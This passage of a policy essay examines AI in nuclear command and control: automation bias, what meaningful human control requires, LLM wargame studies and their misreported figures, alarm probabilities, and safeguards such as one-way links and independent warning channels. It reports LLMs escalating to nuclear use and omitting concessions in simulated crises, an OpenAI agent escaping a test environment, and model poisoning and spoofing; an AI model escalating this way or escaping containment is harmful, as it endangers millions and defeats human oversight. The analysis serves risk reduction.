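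Governments can relieve the time pressure on launch decisions without handing them to a machine. Missile submarines at sea do not have to fire within minutes, and hypersonic weapons do not make them easier to find. Governments can also give other people launch authority in case their leaders are killed. Each British prime minister writes sealed letters to the commanders of the country's missile submarines, with instructions in case an attack destroys the government. A commander who opened the letter could still notice that something was wrong. Delegation has its own dangers, because it leaves a terrible decision to an officer with very little information. But an enemy that wants to prevent retaliation has to account for that officer much as it would for a machine.

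Automated retaliation also deters an enemy only if the enemy knows about it and believes it works. A state that advertises such a system gives its rivals a reason to attack the sensors or feed them false data, and to worry in every crisis about what the system will do. Lowther and McGiffin's argument is strongest for a state whose forces could not survive a first strike and whose leaders have no successors. The United States is not in that position, though a smaller nuclear power might believe it is.

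Not all of the existing pledges would prevent such a system. Supporters of Perimetr could say that humans control it, since leaders switch it on and officers launch the rockets. The Lima sentence might even permit the American proposal, if choosing the responses in advance counted as a president making "the decision to use nuclear weapons". The second paragraph of resolution 80/23 excludes the proposal more clearly, and so do Bessent's words about autonomy, if they describe what Xi also accepted. A future text could remove the doubt by requiring that a person give the order after an attack is reported, rather than in advance. The British letters and the officers in the Soviet bunker would meet that requirement, but a machine with a list of prepared responses would not.

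## Whether people stay in control when AI supplies the information

A rule requiring a person to give the launch order after a reported attack would not restrict where the report comes from. A president with sole authority over nuclear weapons could give the order in person and still be reacting to an account of events put together by software.

### The false-confidence argument

Shanahan thinks the growing consensus behind the pledges of human control draws attention away from this harder problem. He argues that AI used throughout nuclear command and the intelligence and conventional systems around it may give leaders false confidence in the information they act on, even if no machine overrules them.

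A warning might reach a president through several programs. Sensors and intelligence agencies produce far more material than anyone can read, so one program filters out what it classes as noise. Another ranks the rest by how threatening it looks, and an LLM condenses the top of the list into a paragraph. Even if each program works well on its own, the ranking cannot include a signal that the filter dropped, and the summary may leave out an analyst's doubt about an item. The president reads a short, clear text without being able to see what is missing from it.

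Removing the filters would not help much, because a leader with only a few minutes needs a person or system to choose what to show. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current AI may overwhelm decision-makers with information in a crisis and amplify the blind spots of human thinking.

Leaders have always depended on other people's summaries. No president would have read raw radar data in 1983, and Shanahan concedes that some effects of AI may differ little from what came before. But a president can ask a general how he knows something, hear him hesitate, and then ask an admiral whose staff looked at different evidence. An LLM can also answer questions, but the explanation it generates may not describe how it reached its conclusion. If several agencies use the same model, their agreement is also weaker evidence than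 it appears.

AI could also make the information more accurate. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman, an American arms company, was developing in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks. The software assesses whether an object is likely to be a missile based on its speed, shape and altitude. Other programs could compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of earlier launches, or detect faulty sensors. These improvements would matter because technical failures caused several of the known nuclear false alarms.

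People also trust a more accurate system more, and they can trust it more than its accuracy justifies. As a warning from conventional war, Agahi cites the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, which killed more than 150 people during a campaign in which the US military used AI to identify targets. She presents it as a case of relying on assessments without properly checking the underlying intelligence. The use of AI in the campaign does not by itself establish that software chose the school, so the case is better evidence about unchecked intelligence than about AI.

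### What control would require

If control means more than the power to say yes or no, the person deciding needs time, independent information, an understanding of how the system goes wrong, and real freedom to refuse.

Leaders need enough time to ask a question and get an answer. Blair's timeline gives a US president about seven minutes to decide, and a briefer would have to spend part of that explaining what AI had contributed. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) notes that leaders under pressure tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, many of the most dangerous options came up in the early days, and the Americans had time to discard them.

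Satellites and ground radars, which detect missiles in different ways, currently provide independent information. If a program combined their data into a single assessment, the president would receive only that assessment, and a fault in the program could corrupt the information from both. To keep the sources independent, someone would have to see each sensor's result before the software merges them.

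Understanding the system's errors is harder because nobody has the necessary data on nuclear attacks. Michael Klare and Xiaodon Liang, in the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024), point out that engineers would have to train a warning algorithm largely on simulations. The algorithm might then learn patterns that exist only in the simulations, which is known as overfitting. An algorithm trained on thousands of simulated surprise attacks might mistake a conventional strike, or a single nuclear explosion meant as a demonstration, for the start of an all-out assault. An officer can know that such errors are possible but have no idea how often to expect them.

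The president is formally free to refuse to act on the AI's information. People further down the chain of command may not be. Petrov's orders, for example, required him to pass the alarm on. Fear of blame also discourages refusal, because an officer who follows the machine can blame it for a mistake but has no excuse for wrongly overriding it.

Refusing to act on an alarm is also riskier for a state that expects to lose most of its force within minutes than for one whose submarines can retaliate later. Human control therefore depends partly on a state's weapons, as well as on its software.

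### The dispute over "meaningful human control"

The phrase "meaningful human control" became common after 2013, when the British campaign group Article 36 used it in the debate over autonomous weapons. Almost everyone in that debate accepts that a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on is not in meaningful control, but they disagree about what else meaningful control requires.

According to Klare and Liang, having a human "in the loop" of nuclear command historically meant that people checked and analysed information from the warning systems, dealt with technical faults, and made the launch decision. If so, a pledge limited to the launch decision, like the one from Lima, does not protect the other tasks.

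The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more demanding definition of meaningful human control in 2018. A system must respond to the reasons that matter to the people responsible for it, and its results must be traceable to at least one person who understands what it does and accepts responsibility. A warning program that raised an alarm because of a quirk in its training data would fail the first condition, even if the president then gave the launch order personally, because no human would count the quirk as a reason.

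US policy on autonomous weapons deliberately refers to "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" rather than human control, because a person can exercise judgement when designing or deploying a weapon without controlling it by hand afterwards. This reasoning is sensible for a guided missile but harder to accept for nuclear command, since approving automatic responses in peacetime would also count as judgement.

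In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) argue that a promise of human control can create a false sense of security, because operators may trust a system too much, or distrust it so much that they hesitate when speed matters. They propose an agreed ceiling on the probability of an accidental launch, for instance one in ten million per year, instead of a defined role for humans. Any mix of people and machines that kept the probability below that ceiling would be acceptable.

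They would estimate that probability with an event tree, a diagram that follows an error through each safeguard that might stop it. In an example with invented numbers, software reports a missile that does not exist, a backup system fails to correct the error one time in 100, and the human operators fail to notice it one time in 100. If those failures are independent, the error gets past both one time in 10,000. But if the operators' display draws on the same faulty data as the backup, they may miss nearly everything the backup missed, and the figure rises towards one in 100 even though humans are still in the loop.

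Saltini and Pan admit that their method handles human and organisational failures poorly, which is a serious weakness when the human is the safeguard. They also accept that governments may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence. They think trying would still be worthwhile because it would show how little the pledges guarantee.

People disagree about why human control matters. Some value it because people catch errors, so a machine that made fewer errors than the officers would be a reason to remove the officers. Others think somebody must answer for a decision that could kill millions, which no reduction in errors would change. The pledges draw on both ideas without separating them. For reducing the risk of war, the relevant idea is catching errors, and human control helps with that only when the person has the time, evidence and freedom to catch them.

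### Experiments on automation bias

Psychologists have studied automation bias since the 1990s, mostly in aviation. In an experiment that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999, people monitored simulated flight instruments, some of them with a computer aid that was highly but not perfectly reliable. Those with the aid did worse. They missed events the aid failed to report, and followed its wrong advice even when other, fully reliable instruments showed it was wrong. The second error is more worrying for nuclear warning because it suggests that an independent source is of limited use to someone who has already accepted the computer's advice.

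Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran the main experiment in a security setting, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some then received a suggestion from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answers. Horowitz and Kahn examined how often people changed their answers depending on how much they already knew about AI.

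People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and this bias levelled off among those who knew most. The results also depended on the difficulty of the task, the participants' confidence in themselves, and whether the aid was described as highly competent.

This finding complicates the usual proposal to educate leaders about AI. A short briefing might lead a wary general to trust the system too readily. But the participants were members of the public, who lost nothing if they misidentified a plane. Officers train for years on their own equipment, and the prospect of starting a nuclear war might make them far more cautious, or so anxious that they accept whatever answer the system gives. The experiment shows that over-trust varies with knowledge, but it does not measure how large the effect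 would be in a nuclear command post.

### When language models play the leaders

Other researchers have let LLMs make the decisions in imaginary crises. In one of the first such studies, published in 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta run groups of eight fictional nations. Several of the models tended to escalate. Those models are now several generations old, so the study is mainly of historical interest, but it set the pattern for later work.

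In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso, Ganz and colleagues (2024) had more than 200 national security experts, in teams, play a two-move crisis between the United States and China, and had LLMs simulate the same teams. Humans and models agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions and differed systematically on the rest. The models' aggressiveness changed with the instructions, and results also depended on whether a model first wrote out a discussion among the players or simply named the team's actions. The simulated discussions contained little real exchange, and the simulations could not account for the players' backgrounds and preferences.

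Because of that sensitivity, a staff officer who uses a model as an adviser might change the format of a request and get more aggressive advice without asking for it.

The largest recent study is *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. It set OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash against each other as leaders of rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention, and then chose an action that could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to an attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. The models saw each action as a description without a number.

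None of the models used any of the eight options for making concessions. The mildest action any of them took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which accounted for about 7% of choices. Nuclear threats rarely made an opponent back down.

The most important result for nuclear advice is that GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons far more often in games with deadlines. Without a deadline, it crossed the threshold for nuclear use in only 17% of its games and lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it crossed the threshold in every game and won 75% of them. Payne suggests that its safety training strongly discouraged nuclear use but that pressure could override this, though he cannot prove it from outside OpenAI. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the scenario. Still, a government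 that tested a model only without time pressure would have learned little about the advice it would give in the last minutes of a crisis.

The game encouraged escalation. Its rules generally gave territory to the side that took the more escalatory action, and a big enough lead won the game. In one scenario, the models read that whoever struck first would probably survive and whoever hesitated faced annihilation. Another included the line "all options must be considered". Payne replies that the models behaved very differently under identical prompts, so the wording cannot have determined the outcome. That is partly right, but prompts can push every player towards escalation and still leave differences between them. No people played the same game, so the study cannot show how much more readily the models used nuclear weapons than human players would have.

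For *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran their own wargame, with AI players as two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute. They conclude that nobody yet knows what causes the escalation. It might be the training text, the safety training, the prompts or the rules of the game, and each would call for a different remedy.

### What the 95% figure counts

News reports of Payne's study mostly led with the figure 95%, which appears in the paper for two different findings. Payne reports that both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, which includes announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration, in 95% of games. He also reports that 95% of games "saw tactical nuclear use", meaning the use of nuclear weapons on the battlefield. Each figure corresponds to 20 of 21 games.

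Published accounts differ on whether the 95% figure refers to nuclear threats or nuclear use. King's College London's own announcement, *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, says that the models threatened nuclear strikes in 95% of scenarios. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* reports at least one detonation in 20 of 21 matches. Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* gives both versions.

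Even the stronger version counts games rather than decisions. A 40-turn game with a single nuclear strike by one side counts the same as a game in which both sides used nuclear weapons repeatedly. AI Frontiers is therefore wrong to say that the models reached for the nuclear trigger "95% of the time". The paper lists 28 choices at or above the level of nuclear use, including only those followed by another turn because Payne was measuring the response. Even if both sides had also used nuclear weapons on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70 out of roughly 650 choices, or about 11%.

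The category is also broader than its name suggests, because it includes every action from a limited nuclear strike upwards, and two of those higher steps are only threats to attack cities. A game could therefore in principle reach the category without any nuclear explosion. Payne mentions three instances of states making such threats without the full consequences of nuclear war, so the number of games with actual nuclear use may be somewhat below 20.

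Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* reports tactical nuclear use in about 75% of games. The gap may arise because the article counts players instead of games. By the paper's figures for each model, 32 of the 42 players (76%) reached the threshold.

Another figure has been misreported. Jacobs, in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, writes that the models took actions beyond what their own reasoning supported in 86% of games. In the paper, 86% is the share of games with an accident, which the program introduced at random to imitate technical failures and unauthorised acts. Two of the three all-out nuclear wars in the tournament resulted from such accidents, after GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action.

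The study is not reassuring even with the figures corrected. Payne told Axios, in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that the models crossed the nuclear threshold "routinely". In most games, at least one of the three models used nuclear weapons at some point, though the game rewarded escalation.

### The objection that no government would let a model decide

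AI Frontiers dismisses the whole line of research as a distraction. It argues that no leader would give up the most important decision of a lifetime or blindly follow a machine against their own judgement. Authoritarian rulers are even less inclined to share power than elected ones. One study of more than 9,000 requests for AI-related work published by the Chinese armed forces found none for nuclear decisions. Payne agrees on the main point, writing that "no one proposes that LLMs should make nuclear decisions".

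The objection is convincing about launch authority but weaker about advice, because it concerns a leader who has already formed a judgement that a machine then contradicts. Shanahan argues that the software helps to form that judgement. AI Frontiers accepts much of this later in the same article, warning that errors in military AI and overconfident users could lead people into war. The Princeton scholar Tong Zhao, whom Jacobs quotes, likewise doubts that any state will hand over control soon, but expects that very short timelines will give planners stronger incentives to rely on AI.

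Payne's results raise two concerns about AI advice. A model that never selects a concession when it plays a leader may also omit concessions when it drafts options for a real one. The president would still choose freely, but from a list the model had already shortened. The models also differed so much that the advice a government received in a crisis might depend on which company supplied its model.

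The models' predictions could also fail at decisive moments. Claude forecast its opponents' moves fairly accurately for most of the tournament. But on turn 11 of one 12-turn game, when it was close to winning, it took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. People would find it particularly hard to distrust an adviser in time if it was usually right and then wrong at the decisive moment.

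These inferences come from simulations in which models played leaders. None of the three studies tested the arrangement governments are most likely to adopt, in which a person is in charge and an LLM advises them. Governments would learn more from an experiment with serving officers, realistic deadlines and some deliberately wrong advice than from another tournament between models.

### Why the same alarm can mean two different things

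A leader who knew a warning system's exact error rates would still need other information to interpret an alarm. The following example illustrates this with hypothetical numbers.

Suppose a system detects 99.9% of attacks and gives one false alarm in every 100,000 checks. If it checked once an hour, it would give a false alarm about every 11 years. Suppose also that in calm times the chance that an attack is under way at any given check is one in ten million. Over ten million checks, the system would detect about one real attack and give about 100 false alarms, so about 1% of its alarms would be real.

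If a crisis raised the chance of attack to one in 10,000 per check, ten million checks would include about 1,000 attacks. The system would detect 999 of them and still produce about 100 false alarms. An alarm would now be true about 91% of the time, even though the equipment and the signal had not changed.

The general rule is Bayes' theorem, which has a simple form when written as odds:

odds of attack after the alarm = odds of attack before the alarm × (chance of an alarm if there is an attack ÷ chance of an alarm if there is none)

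The fraction in brackets is 0.999 ÷ 0.00001, or 99,900. The alarm multiplies the odds by that amount in every situation, so the result depends on the starting odds, which statisticians call the prior.

| Chance of attack before the alarm | Chance that the alarm is true |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% |

A leader's prior, the estimated chance of an attack before the alarm, comes from intelligence about the enemy's forces, the enemy leader's speeches, the news, and the leader's own sense of the rival. AI may have influenced most of these. If a summary written by an LLM makes an enemy's mobilisation look ten times more dangerous than it is, a prior that should be one in a million becomes one in 100,000. The leader would then read the alarm as a 50% chance of attack instead of 9%. Inspecting the warning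 system would not reveal the error, because the sensors don't measure the prior and the system worked correctly.

The same evidence may also count twice. If warning software raises its rating because of intelligence on an enemy's readiness, and the president then gives the rating extra weight because of the same intelligence, the chance of attack will seem much higher than it is.

The example has so far held the error rate constant, but a crisis can change it. Conventional missiles, jamming and damaged sensors would all make false alarms more common. If false alarms became 100 times more common, only about 9% of alarms in the crisis would be true, but a leader relying on the peacetime error rate would still put the figure at 91%.

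An independent sensor can correct much of this. Suppose that, in the original crisis case, a second, equally good system finds nothing when it should be able to see the missiles. The chance of a real attack falls from 91% to about 1%. But this calculation holds only if the two systems fail for unrelated reasons. If the same software interprets data from both, the second result may add little to the first.

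## Technical and organisational safeguards a state can adopt alone

A state can take most precautions in engineering, staffing and war planning without a rival's permission. For example, it can design its warning systems so that they don't fail for the same reasons. Herbert Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, offers governments five principles. According to the article, humans remain the most important part of nuclear command, and nobody can judge the risk of AI in nuclear command without looking at the forces it serves. States shouldn't count on agreements to limit such AI, because they could not check each other's software. They can still reduce the risks of their own AI, and in some places AI may strengthen human control.

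### Sorting uses of AI by the cost of a mistake

Most proposals first rank uses of AI by how much harm an error could do and whether that harm could be undone. If maintenance software wrongly predicts that a pump will last another year, the pump breaks and a technician replaces it. If a program that assesses attacks reports missiles that don't exist, officers may have only minutes to find the error, and a launch in response could not be undone.

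Lin lists six conditions that make a use less risky:

- mistakes cost little;
- companies already do something similar, so armed forces can learn from them;
- people have time to review the output;
- they can check it against known facts;
- the rest of the system works without the AI;
- something independent of the AI can limit the damage if it fails.

Scheduling maintenance meets all or nearly all of these criteria. Attack assessment, by contrast, has enormous stakes, no close civilian equivalent and very little time for review, and officers may not know for certain whether an assessment was right until missiles land or fail to arrive. How the state designs the warning system and what its forces do after an alarm determine whether the system can run without the AI and whether anything would limit the damage from a mistake.

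Lin suggests that a use of AI makes more sense the more conditions it meets, though he concedes that the conditions have no common scale. Simply counting them could therefore mislead. He says an AI that launched missiles would be less risky if someone could disable them in flight, though this would not make it acceptable. Where a mistake could start a nuclear war, it seems safer to require designers to meet all the remaining conditions, without trading one against another.

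In *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), Hruby and Miller (2021) rank uses of AI by benefit, risk and effect on strategic stability, meaning whether they give a state reason to strike first or build more weapons. They rate AI that protects communications from hackers and reroutes messages around damage as the best use, and automated retaliation as the worst. They would also ban fully autonomous nuclear-armed vehicles, which could change course and choose a target without human help.

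Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, proposes firmer limits in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). He would physically disconnect early-warning AI from launch authority and keep AI out of choosing nuclear targets. The table compares these positions with those of Austin Long and the other participants in the Federation of American Scientists roundtable.

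| Use of AI | What a mistake could do | Where the authors stand |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance and logistics | A part fails or supplies arrive late | Lin, Long and the roundtable would start here |
| Cyber defence and message routing | An order arrives late, or a hacker gets in through the AI | Hruby and Miller rate it the best use, after more research |
| Drafting war plans in peacetime | Staff receive a bad plan but have time to find the fault | Lin and Long see possible benefits with human review; Kimball would bar AI from selecting targets |
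| Early warning and attack assessment | A false alarm or a missed attack | Long expects modest risk; Hruby and Miller urge caution; Kimball wants no physical link to launch |
| Advice to leaders in a crisis | A leader chooses from poor options | Hruby and Miller call the risk relatively low; Lin thinks AI is poorly suited to it; the roundtable thought the risk could be extreme |
| Reassigning targets during a war | Missiles hit the wrong place before anyone notices | Long puts autonomy here at the risky end; Kimball would ban it |
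| Launch | Nuclear war | None would permit it |

The widest disagreement is over using AI to advise leaders, probably partly because the sources were written years apart. In 2021, Hruby and Miller mostly had in mind programs that combine sensor feeds and select frames of drone video. By the time the roundtable met in 2026, an LLM could act as an adviser and recommend a course of action. Hruby and Miller also suggested that decision-support software should always offer non-nuclear responses alongside nuclear ones. This suggestion is still useful, as it would partly address the worry, raised by Payne's wargames, that a model might omit milder options from a president's list.

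Kimball's proposed ban on AI in target selection would be hard to apply because US targeting already relies on machine learning to sort satellite images. A government would have to decide where sorting ends and selection begins. Long thinks this use of machine learning may prevent errors such as the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999.

### Firebreaks against gradual expansion

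Software approved for one task can gradually come to be used for another. Planners might adopt a program to predict which missiles need repair, then use it to report which are ready to fire, and then to recommend which to use. To prevent this, the Federation of American Scientists suggests "firebreaks", which would require an agency to review and test a tool again and obtain fresh political approval before moving it to a more sensitive function. There is pressure to expand the use of AI. Kimball quotes the head of US Strategic Command telling Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to the command's mission.

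The Arms Control Association's *Firebreaks* project, announced in February 2026 with two partner organisations, uses "firebreak" more broadly, for any specific measure that prevents the worst results of AI in nuclear operations. The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* says the partners plan to list such measures, test them in tabletop exercises for the United States, and then ask specialists on other nuclear powers whether they would work there. For now, Kimball's examples are the clearest. They are easier to verify than a requirement for a "meaningful" human role, which officials could dispute for years, because an auditor inside the government could check whether a cable exists.

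The Federation of American Scientists' memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* proposes that five US defence and nuclear bodies write a common testing standard covering hallucinations, automation bias and attacks on the software. It does not propose an error rate at which a system would fail the test.

### Separate networks and one-way links

If the computers that assess attacks have no connection to those that transmit launch orders, a fault in the assessment software cannot produce an order by itself. Where data must pass between two networks, engineers can use a one-way link, often called a data diode, which has a transmitter at one end, a receiver at the other and no hardware for a reply. An experimental AI program could then receive a copy of the radar data without being able to alter the original or write to the official warning display.

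People can carry software onto computers that are isolated from outside networks. Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, probably reached their isolated control computers on USB drives. Isolation can also be less complete than its designers believe. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* cites a recent case in which an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and accessed outside infrastructure. The incident is not direct evidence about nuclear networks, but it supports using several barriers rather than relying on a model to behave as expected.

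Separation is also at odds with the direction of US planning. Hruby and Miller, who expect the new command network for conventional forces to use AI, report that in 2020 General John Hyten, then vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said this network and nuclear command would have to inform each other. Even a perfect one-way link would carry false reports from the conventional network as well as true ones, and a president who believed a false report could act on it despite the technical separation.

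### Independent warning channels

Besides comparing satellite and radar data, a state can add a human check. According to Hruby and Miller, when the Russian system detects a launch, it automatically warns the leadership, while the operator on duty reports through a separate channel and can argue that the alarm is an error.

A fault can still enter at a point the channels share. In November 1979, someone loaded a training tape into a working computer at the US warning centre, and the centre's screens showed a Soviet attack. Lin argues that an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have classified the attack as real, because a realistic exercise contains everything a real attack would. This depends on where the AI gets its data. Officers resolved the alarm by checking directly with the sensors, which had detected no attack. An AI reading from the computer with the tape would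 have made this error, but one connected directly to the sensors might not have.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much a shared component can matter. Suppose two channels each give a false alarm once in 1,000 checks, for unrelated reasons. The chance of both doing so in the same check is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, which is about once in 114 years at one check an hour.

Now suppose that both channels pass their data through one AI model, and that a fault in the model misleads both once in 10,000 checks. The chance of a joint false alarm becomes:

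1/10,000 + 1/1,000,000 ≈ 1/9,900

Joint false alarms are now about 100 times more likely, and one would occur roughly every 14 months. The table also shows two possible remedies.

| Arrangement | False alarms from each channel | False alarms from all channels together |
|---|---|---|
| Two unrelated channels | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Both pass through one model | 1.1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 10,000 |
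| Same model, with sensors ten times better | 0.2 in 1,000 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Same model, plus a third channel that bypasses it | 1.1 in 1,000 for two channels, 1 in 1,000 for the third | About 1 in 10,000,000 |

An engineer who tested each channel alone could easily miss the dependence, because each error rate would rise only from 1.0 to 1.1 per thousand checks. Confirming that rise would take hundreds of thousands of checks. Better sensors would barely help, since the model would still mislead both channels once in 10,000 checks. A third channel that bypassed the model would more than restore the lost protection, even if it was no more accurate than the other two.

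The extra channel makes the state more likely to miss a real attack. If each channel misses one real attack in 100 and the state requires all of them to agree, two channels miss about 2% of attacks and three miss about 3%. This matters more to a state that intends to fire before incoming missiles land than to one that intends to wait.

AI also makes it tempting to act before data arrive from the second channel. Hruby and Miller describe a system that has seen preparations at a launch site and then detects a launch there by satellite. It could alert leaders at once and correct the warning later if radar found nothing. The leaders would gain several minutes, but they would begin deciding before radar had checked the evidence. For hypersonic missiles, which ground radar detects late, a state might rely on two types of satellite sensor. These would be less independent than a satellite and a radar,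 because an attack on satellites could disable both types.

### Two-person procedures and manual fallback

US rules forbid anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon, and two officers in a missile launch centre must turn their keys together. This two-person requirement protects against a careless or disloyal individual. It protects much less against false information, since both officers may be looking at the same screen. It also does not apply to the president, who has sole authority to order a nuclear strike.

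Extra checkers may also each assume that someone else has checked. In August 2007, US Air Force crews mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber and flew them from North Dakota to Louisiana. Several teams should have noticed the warheads, but for about a day and a half nobody did. Long thinks AI might help prevent such errors, presumably by keeping better track of weapons. To apply the two-person idea to AI warnings, a state would have to give the two officers different evidence, for instance by showing one the model's assessment and the other the raw radar returns.

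The United States also vets everyone who works with nuclear weapons through a Personnel Reliability Program. Ankit Panda, in his paper for the roundtable, would extend that vetting as AI spreads into nuclear command, partly because some people's behaviour has changed after interacting with AI systems. Lin sees a use for AI in the vetting itself, flagging signs of debt, drug use or misconduct for a person to review. An error in this screening could not start a war, though it might lead to an officer losing their job.

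Manual fallback means that crews can do the work if the AI fails or they stop trusting it, which meets Lin's condition that the rest of the system should work without the AI. The fallback tends to weaken when the AI works well, because officers who rarely assess raw data lose the skill and managers cut posts that seem unnecessary. Some designs would have no workable fallback. Hruby and Miller point out that if a state used dozens or hundreds of satellites to track hypersonic missiles, people could not process all the data in time. A commander could test a fallback by switching the AI off without notice during an exercise and timing the warning team. A manual assessment that took 20 minutes would be too slow if the president had only seven minutes to decide.

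### Testing against manipulated inputs

An enemy can corrupt a model's training data (poisoning) or feed the finished model an input designed to mislead it (spoofing). Researchers have made image-recognition programs misclassify pictures by changing them in ways people cannot see. Hruby and Miller want developers to test for both kinds of attack before a system enters service and to keep checking it afterwards. They warn that a model may also fail suddenly, without an attack, in a situation unlike any in its training data.

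The Federation of American Scientists memo recommends testing AI systems with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, and then subjecting both to simulated attacks. This would show whether operators notice when the software is wrong, which benchmark tests of the model alone cannot show.

Tests can't cover attacks that the testers haven't imagined, and ruling out rare faults takes an enormous number of trials. If a system passes *n* independent tests without a failure, testers can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3 in *n*. To rule out the one-in-10,000 fault in the example above with that confidence, a state would need about 30,000 realistic tests without a failure. A computer might run that many, but no armed force could stage 30,000 exercises with exhausted officers. After a software update, the state would also have to decide how many tests to repeat.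 Testing is therefore much better at finding bad systems than at proving that a good one is safe enough for nuclear warning.

### Independent review of the whole system

The office responsible for each of these safeguards may find it sound and still miss a weakness in how the safeguards connect. In a "failsafe" review, outsiders examine the whole system for ways error, sabotage or hacking could lead to nuclear use. The United States held one in the early 1990s under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2022, Congress called for another, covering nuclear weapons, their command systems and the warning systems. The European Leadership Network has urged nuclear powers to conduct such reviews with attention to malfunctions.

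A reviewer following data from the sensors to the president would have a fair chance of noticing if two supposedly independent channels shared a model. But AI software may change every few months, so a review can soon be out of date. Much of the work must stay secret, so the public cannot tell whether the government fixed the problems reviewers found. People with the necessary clearances also tend to have spent their careers inside the nuclear establishment. To bring in other expertise, the memo on testing proposes giving the Pentagon's research agency and its AI office seats on the Nuclear Weapons Council, which oversees decisions about the arsenal. Kimball goes further and asks for independent audits, as well as regular reports by military officials on the AI they use.

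### Ending reliance on launch on warning

Unlike the safeguards so far, which make a false alarm less likely, a change of posture would make one less dangerous. If a state will not fire until nuclear weapons have exploded on its territory, a false alarm would be exposed within about half an hour, when nothing lands. Attack assessment would then meet more of Lin's conditions, since officers would have time to check the output and a wrong answer would no longer lead straight to a launch.

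A state could reduce its reliance on launching on warning by changing its plans, its weapons or both. Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to move away from postures that call for prompt retaliation. Lin notes that a state that scrapped its silo-based missiles would have no need to launch them on warning, though he takes no position on whether it should. Hruby and Miller describe a compromise proposed by retired Admiral James Winnefeld, called "decide under attack". While missiles appeared to be in flight, the president would decide what the forces should do if nuclear explosions began and killed him or her. The forces would carry out that decision only after confirming several explosions and waiting some hours.

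The deterrence objection is that an enemy might be more willing to attack if it knew that the silo missiles would not be launched before its warheads arrived. It could hope to destroy them all, along with the president and the communications needed to order a reply. On this view, even a small chance that the missiles will be launched in time makes such an attack look pointless. A state could also keep the option of launching early without planning to use it, which would leave the enemy just as uncertain.

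The reply is strong for the United States, which keeps 400 land-based missiles spread among 450 silos. Each missile has normally carried one warhead. An enemy that aimed two warheads at every silo would use 900 warheads to destroy about 400, and would still face the submarines at sea, which by outside estimates carry more than half of the deployed American strategic warheads. Winnefeld's plan also covers the case where the president is killed, because the order would already exist. The enemy would gain little from the American decision to wait, and both countries would be safer from a false alarm.

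This reply depends on submarines that an enemy cannot find and on communications that survive for hours. It would weaken for every state if AI made submarines much easier to track, and it is weaker for a state with few submarines on patrol. Such a state might have to protect its forces, for example with more mobile launchers or better communications, before giving up launch on warning.

Keeping the option in reserve leaves a state exposed to AI false alarms. In 2013 the Obama administration told the Pentagon to look for ways to reduce the role of launch under attack, the American term for a closely related posture, but to keep the ability to use it. Keeping that ability requires fast warning, crews who practise and a president who might be asked to choose within minutes, and a false alarm could still set that process in motion.

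### When a rival can see the safeguard

Retiring silo missiles would reassure a rival because it could confirm by satellite that the silos had been closed, and the owner could not quickly reopen them. A promise to stop launching on warning is much harder to verify because the same missiles would remain in the same silos. Network separation, a third warning channel and tests against spoofing are almost impossible to observe from abroad.

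Some improvements could alarm a rival who saw them. The United States might deploy AI and new satellites to track hypersonic missiles so that its president had more time to decide. Hruby and Miller expect Russia would regard these satellites as part of a missile defence, because accurate tracking also helps interceptors. Satellites that watched mobile launchers prepare to fire would also give earlier warning, but a country with a small arsenal might respond by adopting launch on warning itself. A safeguard that makes a state slower to attack is more likely to reassure its rivals than one that gives it better information.

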